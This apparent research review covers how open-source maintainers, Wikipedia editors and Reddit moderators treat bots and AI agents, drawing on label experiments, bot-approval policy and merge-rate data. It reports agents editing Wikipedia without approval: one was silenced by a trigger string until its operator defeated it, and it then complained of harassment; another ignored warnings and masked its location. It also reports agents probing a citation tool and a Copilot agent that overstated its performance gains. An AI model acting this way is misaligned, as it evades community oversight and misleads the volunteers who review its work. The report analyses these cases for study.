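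The preference for friendliness depended on the bot's message. Respondents preferred the friendly version by 39 to 13 when the bot asked a contributor to sign a licence agreement, but by only 28 to 23 when it told a contributor that a pull request targeted the wrong branch. The researchers suspect that they worded the second scenario poorly, but people may also care less about warmth when they have something to correct.

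The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers told respondents how the two versions differed, which may have made them care about a difference they would otherwise have overlooked. In both scenarios about initiative, the developers in the story rejected the bot's fix, although no respondent gave this as a reason for preferring the bot that waited. Maintainers who receive pull requests from AI agents are probably most like the frequent users, who were split, so the survey gives little reason to expect these maintainers to object to initiative itself.

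### Human and AI labels on the same code

Several experiments have come closer to isolating the effect of identity by changing the label on the same code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements, while *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings. The second paper also summarizes earlier work, as does *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The table combines these accounts.

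| Experiment | What reviewers were told | Participants | Effect of the machine or AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2020) | The author was a man, a woman or a machine | 37 students | Slightly lower acceptance |
| Tang and colleagues (2024) | A language model wrote the code, or nothing | 28 students | More checking of some kinds, and better performance |
| Gai and colleagues (2025) | The engineer had or hadn't used AI | Engineers at a large Chinese technology company | Engineers who used AI rated 9% less competent |
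| Singh and colleagues (2026) | A human or an AI wrote the proposed revision | 385 developers | No statistically supported effect on acceptance |
| Khojah and colleagues (2026) | A language model wrote the code, or nothing | 32 practitioners | Up to 60% more time looking at complex code |
| Butler and colleagues (2026) | The author had or hadn't used AI | 447 Microsoft engineers | No detectable effect on ratings |

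Huang and colleagues' experiment is the oldest. It is also the closest to testing an autonomous bot, because a machine had supposedly written the patch without a person's help. But it concerned an automated repair tool from before modern language models, and the participants were students.

In Gai and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves rated engineers who used it 0.46 standard deviations lower on competence, while reviewers who had adopted it rated them only 0.02 lower. At the time, 41% of the engineers had adopted AI.

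Butler and colleagues studied 447 engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code at least occasionally. In October and November 2025, each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with deliberate bugs, and rated both the code and its author. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was a junior "Level 1" or a "Principal" engineer, and whether the description included a sentence saying that AI had helped. That sentence lowered the author's competence rating by 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher). The confidence interval excludes a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found, which would be about 0.28 standard deviations on this scale.

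The same engineers rated senior authors 0.18 standard deviations more competent than junior ones for identical code, so the method could detect the effect of an author's label. But the job title was more prominent than the AI label. It appeared beside the author's name and photo in a header that stayed on the screen, while the AI label was one sentence in the text. The study didn't measure how many people noticed the AI label, but some did: among reviews with written feedback, 12% of those with the label mentioned AI, compared with 3% of those without it. The setting also favoured acceptance, because the engineers worked for a company that sells AI coding tools and the label described a colleague who had used AI as an aid.

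Khojah and colleagues found that labelling code as AI-generated can change how long reviewers look at it. Their reviewers read four Python files based on code that people had written before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were released. Some reviewers saw a passage labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to looking time on one complex passage, but almost none on very short passages. The reviewers' eyes moved across the code in steps of the same length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness, although many reviewers said they had been more thorough with the labelled code.

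The extra time may not reflect suspicion, because only the labelled code came with coloured highlighting and the instructions supposedly given to the AI. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers said they used those instructions, some to check whether the code followed them. Giving the unlabelled code the same highlighting and a description of its task would show how much of the effect came from the mention of AI.

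Two of the 2026 experiments, by Singh and colleagues and by Butler and colleagues, found no clear penalty, so the penalty may have faded, at least among developers who are used to AI. Survey results are less favourable. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and mainly by AI. Of these practitioners, 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI pull requests less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human one.

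These answers don't contradict the experiments, because the respondents were recalling or imagining typical AI contributions rather than judging identical code. Those contributions may be worse or come with less explanation. Some questionnaires encourage this. The one in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) referred to low-effort AI contributions and suspected "drive-by" submissions, so its respondents could react to more than authorship.

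None of these experiments tests how volunteers treat a declared AI agent that a stranger sends to their project. They also don't settle how people treat current models, because Butler and colleagues collected their data a year ago and none of the code in Khojah and colleagues' study came from AI. Agents have since become more capable, which should raise trust, but maintainers also receive many more pull requests from them, which could lower it. Researchers could test this by recruiting maintainers who agree to review patches with randomly assigned labels. Sending disguised patches to unsuspecting projects would be more realistic, but it would deceive volunteers and waste their time.

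### Whether a lower rating is bias

Reviewers who rate identical code lower because of a label aren't necessarily making a mistake. In the experiment, the label gives no information about the code because the researchers assigned it at random. But the reviewers don't know this, so they may reasonably apply what they have learned from real contributions.

Suppose 80% of the patches that a project receives from its regular contributors are sound, compared with 50% of those from strangers' AI agents. A maintainer's quick read passes 90% of sound patches and 30% of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a patch is sound once it has passed is:

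- for a regular contributor, (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%
- for an AI agent, (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

A maintainer who wants to be 90% sure that a patch is sound would merge the regular contributor's patch and ask for more evidence about the agent's, even if the two were identical. If the project has excellent tests and its checks as a whole pass only 1% of unsound patches, the chance that the patch is sound rises to 99.7% for the regular contributor's and 98.9% for the agent's, and the maintainer can merge both.

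This suggests a way to tell inference from prejudice. A reviewer who uses the label as evidence should rely on it less when better evidence is available, while a prejudiced reviewer would still mark the work down. None of the experiments in the table varies both the label and the quality of the tests. Khojah and colleagues' results fit the inference explanation somewhat better, since the label added the most time where the code was hard to check.

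Gai and colleagues' results suggest prejudice, because the whole penalty came from the reviewers with the least experience of AI. If AI use were a reliable warning sign, reviewers who knew the tools well should have responded to it too. However, the experienced reviewers used AI themselves and had an interest in not thinking less of people who did. There is also a sound reason to rate the person lower but not the code, since a good patch is weaker evidence of its author's skill if AI wrote part of it.

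The same question arises about the lower ratings that the engineers in Butler and colleagues' study gave to junior authors. The researchers call this bias, but a junior title may also be a reasonable clue to hidden faults in the code. It is a poor reason to rate the code less readable, as the engineers also did, because they could judge that by reading it.

A reviewer also needs an accurate idea of how often each kind of contributor is wrong to draw a sound inference. The gap in merge rates across GitHub is a bad guide, because bots withdraw many of their own pull requests when newer versions come out. The students who judged the refactoring bot by its earlier work had a better method, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent because people with very different levels of skill and care can use the same model. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem to have adjusted to this. For AI pull requests,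 they put less weight on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person instructing the AI and on keeping the change small.

Two identical patches can also differ in value because of what happens after the merge. A human contributor may answer questions, fix a later bug and eventually become a maintainer, while an agent's operator may do none of this. A maintainer who prefers the human's patch for these reasons isn't misjudging the code. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review when the pull request came from AI, compared with 14.6% when it came from a person.

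### The disclosure dilemma

People who submit AI-written work face a dilemma if disclosing that AI wrote it makes rejection more likely. The case for hiding it depends on how much more likely rejection becomes, how likely they are to be found out, and whether maintainers have a legitimate use for the information.

Evidence that disclosing AI use lowers acceptance is mixed. In 13 experiments outside software, Schilke and Reimann (2025, summarized by Butler and colleagues) found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, even if only for proofreading. People also trusted that person less than an AI system that did the same task alone. So contributors who disclose a little help could lose more trust than one might expect. But Butler and colleagues found no penalty for AI help among the engineers they studied, and some projects try to make disclosure attractive. Hora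 and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, quote the Terraform infrastructure project, which asks people using AI agents to say so in the title of a pull request "for expedited processing".

If disclosing AI use makes a pull request less likely to be merged, hiding it avoids that penalty only when maintainers don't notice. Suppose a project merges 40% of a sender's pull requests when they disclose AI use and 50% when they successfully hide it. Maintainers detect one attempt in ten, reject that request and trust the sender less afterwards. Hiding then yields 0.9 × 50 = 45 merges per 100 requests, five more than disclosure, but the sender is also caught ten times. If each discovery loses the sender more than half a future merge, disclosure is the better choice. A regular contributor has far more than that to lose. Someone who never expects to return loses almost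 nothing, so the temptation to hide AI use is strongest for the strangers whom maintainers have least reason to trust.

None of the experiments measured how such a discovery affects a sender's standing. Many people clearly don't disclose their AI use, though. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), only 13.9% of the pull requests disclosed AI use at the outset, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The sample contains only work that maintainers had recognized as AI slop, their term for low-quality AI-generated contributions, so it can't show how much concealed AI work goes unnoticed. Some senders may also not have thought to mention AI.

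Maintainers use authorship to decide how to spend their time, which weakens the argument for concealing AI help to avoid prejudice. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the rules of Spec Kit, which ask contributors to disclose AI help because otherwise it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". Tang and colleagues' participants also performed better when they knew that a language model had written the code, which suggests that the label can help reviewers as well as prejudice them.

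Concealing AI use can also harm contributors who don't use AI. In the earlier example, suppose half of the patches come from regulars and half from agents, and the maintainer can no longer tell which are which. A patch that passes the quick read is now 85% likely to be sound. That is below the 90% the maintainer requires, so regulars must now supply extra evidence too, though the maintainer used to merge their patches after a quick read.

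## Evidence from bots on Wikipedia and Reddit

Wikipedia's editors require anyone who wants to run a bot there to declare it and get permission first, whereas people who submit AI-written code can often choose whether to mention it. Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and Reddit's volunteer moderators depend heavily on one. If newcomers to these sites react to automation as newcomers to software projects do, the findings about stale bots probably apply beyond programmers.

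### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and most changes appear at once. Other editors check them afterwards and can undo, or "revert", them. A faulty bot could therefore damage thousands of pages before anybody noticed. To prevent this, Wikipedia's bot policy sets out an approval process for the English-language edition:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and identifies their own account on its user page.
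2. The operator files a public request that describes the task precisely and links to discussions in which editors agreed that they wanted it done.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes.
4. Other editors comment on the request and the trial, and the group approves or declines the task. It can skip the trial if the task is simple and uncontroversial.
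5. The operator remains responsible for the bot, which includes answering questions about it and repairing any damage. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
6. If the bot malfunctions, editors can use the stop button that many operators provide, and any administrator can block its account. Editors can also ask for a review of the approval, which may end with its being revoked.

The operator doesn't have to reveal a real name. Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, and the site forbids exposing the people behind them. The operator's account history matters because it gives them a reputation to lose.

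The policy also covers much of what developers on GitHub call noise. Bots shouldn't normally make more than 20 edits a minute, and they need specific approval for edits that change nothing a reader can see, because these clutter the lists editors use to follow pages. Unsupervised bots generally aren't allowed to correct spelling either, since a program can't reliably tell a mistake from a deliberately unusual spelling. Orthographic Pedant, which sent unrequested spelling corrections to GitHub projects, would have had little chance of approval on Wikipedia.

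Approval works only if editors trust the people who give it. In 2007, one editor proposed abolishing the approvals group, calling it a self-appointed bureaucracy. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that the group survived and tried letting any qualified person join, but ended the trial after a self-nominated member hastily approved a bot that didn't comply with the rules. Candidates now face a seven-day public discussion.

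### Automated rejection and the loss of newcomers

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined for years. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated whether the community was driving away useful newcomers. They took 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and had raters review each editor's first session of edits. The raters, who didn't know when the edits were made, separated people who were trying to help from those who were vandalizing pages or joking.

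The share of newcomers who were trying to help stayed fairly stable from 2006 onwards, but more of them had their edits reverted. Other editors reverted at least one first-session edit from 6.1% of these newcomers in the first half of 2006, and from 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share who were still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

The extra reverts, which affected another 12.1% of well-meaning newcomers, can't directly account for most of this fall. If a quarter of those newcomers would otherwise have stayed, and the reverts drove all of that quarter away, retention would have dropped by about 3 percentage points, but it dropped by almost 14. Deleted articles drove away some newcomers too, and others may have left after seeing how editors treated someone else. In the stale bot studies, too, the bot reached too few pull requests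 to directly explain the shortfall in merges.

Halfaker and colleagues also examined whether it mattered if an editor made the revert with software. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from an automated tool. Among well-meaning newcomers, a first-session revert was associated with 39% lower odds of staying (converted from the published coefficient). A revert made with a tool was associated with a further 88% reduction in those odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 99%. The sample evidently contained very few well-meaning newcomers who had been reverted with a tool.

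A larger sample of 100,000 newcomers gives a more precise estimate, a further reduction of 49%. But it includes vandals, whom the tools are designed to catch and who were unlikely to become regular editors anyway. Together, the two results make it likely that tool-based reverts put people off more than manual ones, though the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

Most of the tool-based reverts came from programs such as Huggle rather than from bots. Huggle shows a person one suspicious edit after another and lets them reject each with a click. Halfaker and colleagues explain that early disputes over how bots treated registered editors had made bot developers cautious. So Wikipedia's controls on bots may well have protected some newcomers, while people using fast tools rejected edits by many others with less supervision.

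The programs also differed greatly in what happened after a revert. Wikipedia encourages editors whose work has been reverted to discuss it on the article's discussion page. The researchers measured how often experienced editors replied within a week to newcomers who did so.

| How the experienced editor made the revert | Share of newcomers' messages that got a reply |
|---|---|
| By hand | 56% in 2010, down from 67% in 2005 |
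| With Twinkle, which adds buttons to the normal web page | 53% |
| With Rollback, a quick-revert feature | About 30% |
| With Huggle | 7% |
| By a bot | None, because the major bots couldn't reply |

Twinkle and Huggle both help people revert edits, but Twinkle's users replied almost as often as people working by hand. Automation alone therefore doesn't explain why Huggle's users replied less. Huggle encourages its users to move on to the next edit, though they may also have received more messages that didn't deserve an answer. Newcomers wanted a response, since 918 of them tried to start a discussion after a bot reverted their edits. When a stale bot closes a pull request, the contributor is in much the same position unless a maintainer is watching for replies.

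Newcomers also had little influence over the rules these tools enforced. Editors made 348 proposals for new policies in 2006 but only 16 in 2011, and newer editors' changes to existing rules were more likely to be reverted. Public approval gives the community a say over bots, but mostly veterans take part.

### What happened when an anti-vandalism bot stopped

The argument for automated rejection is that it saves work. ClueBot NG uses machine learning to recognize vandalism. When Halfaker and colleagues wrote, it was reverting more than 40,000 edits a month, half of them within five seconds. In the first half of 2011 it went offline four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as a natural experiment.

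While the bot was offline, the typical time to revert a bad edit almost doubled. Editors initially reverted a smaller share of the bad edits made during the outages, but eventually reverted the rest. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that other people and programs took over the bot's work and did it far more slowly. Readers saw vandalism for longer, and volunteers presumably spent time removing it that they could have spent on articles.

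These outages provide stronger evidence of cause than the before-and-after studies of stale bots, because a gradual trend can't easily explain a change that appears when a bot stops and disappears when it returns, four times in six months. Stale bots break down too, as one maintainer told Wessel and colleagues, so researchers could study their outages in the same way. But an outage of a few weeks can show only short-term effects, not whether the bot gradually discourages newcomers or whether editors would have coped without it for years.

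### Moderation bots on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, each with its own volunteer moderators and rules. Moderators can configure a program called AutoModerator to remove posts that contain certain words or come from very new accounts, or to hold them for a person to check. Like maintainers who use the stale bot, each forum's moderators decide whether and how to use AutoModerator, and they do not need approval from the rest of the site.

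Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019). The moderators relied on AutoModerator because it handled large amounts of obvious rule-breaking. But it matched patterns without accounting for context, so it also removed acceptable posts, such as one that quoted an insult to object to it. Moderators had to find and reverse these mistakes, and the researchers recommended better tools for checking how each rule performed.

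In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts to see whether telling users why a moderator or bot removed their post affected what they did next. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. These odds were not significantly lower when the explanation came from a human moderator rather than a bot.

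The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so moderators may have explained more often to people who seemed willing to learn. The comparison between humans and bots also measured whether later posts survived, which tests whether people learned the rules but not whether they felt equally welcome. Even so, a bot seems able to pass on a rule about as well as a person can, though a stale bot's warning usually doesn't contain one.

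### Wikipedia's decisions on AI-written text

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia began organizing to remove AI-generated material in 2023. Deleting an article normally requires a discussion that lasts about a week, but in August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-generated pages without one. During the debate over this change, a volunteer who reviews drafts described an endless stream of terrible ones, and others complained about how long it took to deal with invented facts and references.

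The 2025 rule targeted pages that nobody had checked. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* explains that it covered pages with signs any reasonable reviewer would have removed, such as references to sources that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user. This was a sensible test because an administrator could apply it quickly, without having to guess how much AI help was too much.

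The community then began restricting AI-written text. In November 2025 it adopted a guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to write new articles "from scratch". In March 2026 it extended the ban to text in existing articles, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to Quartz. Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing, as long as it adds no content, or to translate an article from another language if they know that language well enough to check the result.

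The main reason for the guideline is that AI-generated text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, also told Adair (2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*) that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person using the same model. Barkeep49, another editor who supported the guideline, said it was important to Wikipedians that people write the encyclopedia. More accurate models would weaken the argument about content policies but not Barkeep49's.

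A ban on AI text is harder to apply fairly than a rule about fake references, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. Under the guideline, reviewers should not act on style alone and should consider the editor's record and whether the text complies with content policies. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the community widened the rule on fast deletion to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical signs for recognizing them. The discussion left unclear how the rule applies to code, such as Wikipedia's templates and scripts.

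Editors have been more open to AI that leaves the decision to a person. One of them, Tilman Bayer, used a GPT-5 model to check each day's featured article, and it found 56 possible errors in a month. But even the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, can't count on editors to accept its use of AI. In June 2025 it began testing AI-written article summaries and halted the rollout within the month because editors objected so strongly.

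### AI agents that edited Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated and raised the matter on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, and added a notice to its user page. One editor then posted a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, which silenced the agent, and another blocked the account.

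A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what it had been for. The agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. When an editor posted the string again, it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent instead posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment, and it lost the ability to edit even its own discussion page. In a post on an outside blog, it called the block fair but the questioning hostile.

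The block came before the stricter guideline of March 2026. According to Gizmodo, the account was blocked for running unapproved bot scripts, and the agent's blog acknowledged that it "hadn't filed for approval". IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) likewise attributes the block to articles created without approval. Editors could therefore block an AI agent under rules written for much simpler programs. They didn't have to prove that its articles were bad, and at least one of the articles was a competent summary.

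Some editors doubted that the old rules were enough, because an agent can work at a human pace and escape the checks that catch fast bots. This is mainly a problem of detection. Wikipedia's policy defines a bot by whether it makes changes without further human decisions, so a slow agent still needs approval. An agent would struggle to get approval to write articles, because the policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that require human judgement, and writing an article requires it almost throughout.

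TomWikiAssist was easy to deal with because it admitted it was an AI agent when challenged. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and disguised its location by connecting through home internet addresses. Administrators blocked it too. Nobody knows how many agents have edited unnoticed, so these two cases can't show how well detection works.

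Requiring a responsible operator didn't stop a large company's agents either. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all were tests on pages general readers don't see. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that some edits were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems, but said the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

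### How far the comparison with open source goes

On GitHub, a single maintainer can turn on a stale bot, and contributors may learn of it only when it warns them. Wikipedia's process would require the maintainer to show that others wanted the bot and to review its first closures. That process might have caught the problem at Alpine Linux, where the bot closed finished work that was waiting for developers. SaltStack's maintainers got some of the benefit of a trial by running the bot on old issues in small batches. But someone who maintains dozens of projects alone has no approvals group to consult, and would probably give up on the bot rather than organize one.

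Requiring approval for bots doesn't seem to have been enough to make Wikipedia welcoming. Newcomers became much less likely to stay while the requirement was in place, and growth in active contributors also slowed in projects that adopted the stale bot without such approval. Neither result shows that the bots were the main cause, and no study has directly compared communities that require approval with those that don't. For newcomers, it may matter more whether they get a usable reason for a bot's action and whether someone answers their questions, both of which a project can provide without a formal approval process.

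Having an accountable operator helps on both Wikipedia and GitHub, though GitHub ties agents to accounts more weakly. A pull request from an AI agent counts towards its user's limit, but that user may be new and have no record of good work. Wikipedia expects people to have relevant experience before they operate a bot. A software project could ask the same of people who submit work through agents, though this would turn away some capable newcomers.

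Wikipedia and open-source projects differ most in when they review changes. A Wikipedia edit is usually public before anyone checks it, so an undetected agent can mislead readers straight away. Open-source projects already require approval for every change, whoever makes it, so an unwanted agent mostly wastes reviewers' time. Wikipedia therefore has more reason to require agents to get permission in advance, and the same rules would do less to protect a software project.

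Software is also often easier to check. Automated tests can show that a patch fixes a bug without breaking much else, while a Wikipedia editor has to check whether each reference in an AI-written article supports the text. A ban on AI text is therefore more attractive to Wikipedia than a ban on AI code is to a well-tested project, although some software projects have banned AI code too. Reddit is an even weaker guide than Wikipedia to how software projects will react, because most posts take minutes to write and nobody has to maintain them. Someone who accepts an automated removal there might react very differently when a bot closes a patch that took them a week.

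## What the records of AI agents' pull requests show

Since 2025, researchers have used GitHub's records to measure how often projects merge AI agents' pull requests and to look for reasons when they don't. Nearly all the records date from 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

### How researchers recognize an agent's pull request

Researchers identify agents' pull requests by the traces the agents leave. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset that covers five agents. Devin posts from its own bot account. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent and Cursor put their names at the start of branch names. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude as co-author.

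A developer can rename an agent's branch or delete its credit, and the pull request then looks human. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) therefore defines its "human" group as pull requests without detected agent markers. Such groups almost certainly include some hidden agent work. If projects merge that work less often than people's own, it lowers the apparent human merge rate, and studies understate the gap between agents and people.

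*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version of the dataset that ends on 1 August 2025 and contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), because it also includes the review comments. A later version adds Google's agent Jules and runs to 24 October 2025, with 71,677 pull requests from 6,673 projects with more than 100 stars. Many papers published in 2026 therefore describe the agents of mid-2025.

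### Merge rates by agent

One of the earliest studies, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 projects. All were submitted between 24 February and 30 April 2025 and were no longer open. The projects had merged 83.8% of them.

Later comparisons found large differences between agents. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) counted only closed pull requests from the earlier version of AIDev. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used the later version and counted open pull requests as unmerged.

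| Author of the pull request | Account that opens it | Merged, closed requests only (to August 2025) | Merged, all requests (to October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The developer's own | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude Code | The developer's own | 71.3% | 65.4% |
| Cursor | Usually the developer's own | 74.6% | 52.4% |
| Jules | A bot account | Not included | 58.1% |
| Devin | A bot account | 55.5% | 55.1% |
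| Copilot | A bot account | 55.0% | 50.8% |
| People (no agent marker found) | Their own | 82.6% | Not included |

Projects merged a slightly larger share of Codex's pull requests than of people's. But Codex also supplied about two-thirds of the agents' closed pull requests, so it raises their overall merge rate. According to calculations from the published figures, projects merged 77% of all the agents' closed pull requests, but only 58% of those from agents other than Codex.

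The gap in merge rates between Codex and Copilot remains when they do the same kind of work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) compared them by type of task and found that projects merged 81% of Codex's new features and 82% of its bug fixes, compared with 38% and 42% of Copilot's. Averaged over all types of task, the rates were 83% and 45%.

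Codex's large share of the data can reverse a result. Yu and colleagues compared pull requests with and without a "Co-authored-by" line, which agents often add themselves. Projects merged 55.6% of those with the line and 77.5% of those without it. Codex, which rarely adds the line, accounts for this apparent penalty for disclosing AI help. With Codex excluded, the merge rate was 23.7 percentage points higher for pull requests with the line than for those without it.

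Disclosure doesn't explain this advantage either. The advantage was largest for Copilot, whose pull requests without the disclosure line were mostly single-commit drafts. It disappeared when the researchers compared only Copilot pull requests with several commits, within the same projects.

### When the person running the agent decides

Much of Codex's high merge rate comes from people merging their own agent's work. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software run faster. Among those merged, the person who opened the pull request also merged it in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. More than two-thirds of these self-merges happened within an hour, and 97% of the fast ones had no human comment. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran likewise found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests.

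The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio project, used Codex to write a fix meant to store some data for reuse, and merged it four minutes after opening it. The new code never saved the data, so the program kept recalculating it. GitHub counts this as an accepted contribution, although only the owner had accepted it.

Self-merging can't explain the whole difference between agents. Cursor's operators also merged their own work, yet projects merged 42% of Cursor's performance fixes, compared with 50% of Copilot's. Even when an agent has a separate bot account, the decision to merge its work may not be independent. A project's maintainer can assign a task to Copilot and then merge the result, and the record will list a bot as the author and a person as the one who merged it.

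Merge rates for outsiders alone would be much better evidence of how communities receive agents, but the available figures are poor substitutes. Qi and colleagues report that projects merged 77% of performance fixes from accounts that owned the project, 51% from previous contributors and only 6% (3 of 48) from accounts with no connection to it. The 6% may not be the rate for strangers, because GitHub also lists an agent's bot account as unconnected until the project has merged one of its pull requests. About nine in ten of these fixes came from the accounts of Copilot and Devin, and a project's own maintainers may have submitted some of them while trying out an agent.

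Insiders don't always have a higher merge rate. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), developers who owned some of a project's code had about 73% of their AI-assisted pull requests merged, while those who owned none had 84.8% merged. But only 1,797 people in these projects had submitted AI-assisted work, compared with 24,000 who had submitted their own, and the outsiders in that smaller group may have been unusually careful or have chosen easy tasks.

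### Agents and people in the same projects

Popular projects differ in how strict they are, so it is fairer to compare agents and people within the same projects. *Will It Survive?* (2026) lists 256 projects that had received pull requests from both by August 2025. These projects had merged 2,302 of the 4,563 pull requests from agents (50%) and 2,386 of the 3,132 from people (76%). The agents' rate is still above the 37% that Wyrich and colleagues found for rule-based bots across GitHub.

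Watanabe and colleagues matched each Claude Code pull request with one that the same developer had sent to the same project without the agent. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others, so developers' rejection rate was about 16% with the agent and 9% without it.

This 7-percentage-point gap is much smaller than the 26-point gap in the other study, which suggests that much of the wider gap comes from who submits agents' work and why. However, the two studies covered different agents and projects. Watanabe and colleagues also dropped 176 agent pull requests because they couldn't find enough matching ones, which probably excluded many newcomers to a project.

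Even the smaller gap may not reflect the quality of the code. About 40% of the Claude Code pull requests combined several purposes, such as adding a feature and reorganizing old code, which makes them harder to review. Only 12% of the human ones did. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's needed no revision, close to the 58.5% of human ones.

### Why projects turn agents' work down

Most rejections come without an explanation. Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions under 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and recorded the main reason for each rejection. The table shows the more common or revealing reasons.

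| Main reason for rejection | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| Another solution replaced it | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Inactivity by the author or the project | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| It was only an experiment | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Too large to review | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| It introduced bugs or broke something | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Weak design | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| No confidence in AI-generated code | 0.2% | 0.0% |

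Only one of the agents' 545 pull requests failed mainly because a maintainer distrusted AI-generated code. The same distrust may explain some of the rejections that came without feedback, so the true share could be much higher. Most pull requests from people also got no feedback, so silence alone isn't a sign of hostility to agents.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a reason for rejection more often because it also counted failed tests as evidence. Of 353 rejections, it attributed 35.7% to technical failures and 31.2% to circumstances such as duplicates, inactivity or a newer version, and left 33.1% unexplained. A failed test doesn't prove why a pull request was rejected, but it is better evidence than a discussion with no comments.

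According to Farrag's summary of another study, by Ehsani and colleagues (2026), agents' pull requests most often went unmerged because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed. Larger changes were also less likely to be merged. Reviewers' silence, which accounts for many of the human pull requests that stale bots close, therefore affects agents too.

An unexplained rejection probably does less harm when an agent wrote the patch. A newcomer who spent a week on a patch may give up on the project, while someone who spent ten minutes instructing an agent has lost little. But newcomers also use agents to learn how a project works, and they need an explanation as much as anyone else.

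Maintainers often had good reason to reject agents' performance fixes, whether or not they knew it. Qi and colleagues ran 23 rejected fixes whose pull requests gave a measured improvement, and only six achieved at least half of that improvement. One reviewer asked how much time a Copilot fix for a video game would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request closed four hours after it opened.

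Merged fixes didn't always work either. In a separate test of 30 of them, 18 delivered the claimed improvement and three fell short of it. The other nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. The researchers chose and tested the two samples differently, so the results don't show how much better merged fixes are. But they show that a merge is weak evidence that an agent's work was good.

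### When the agent or its operator stops answering

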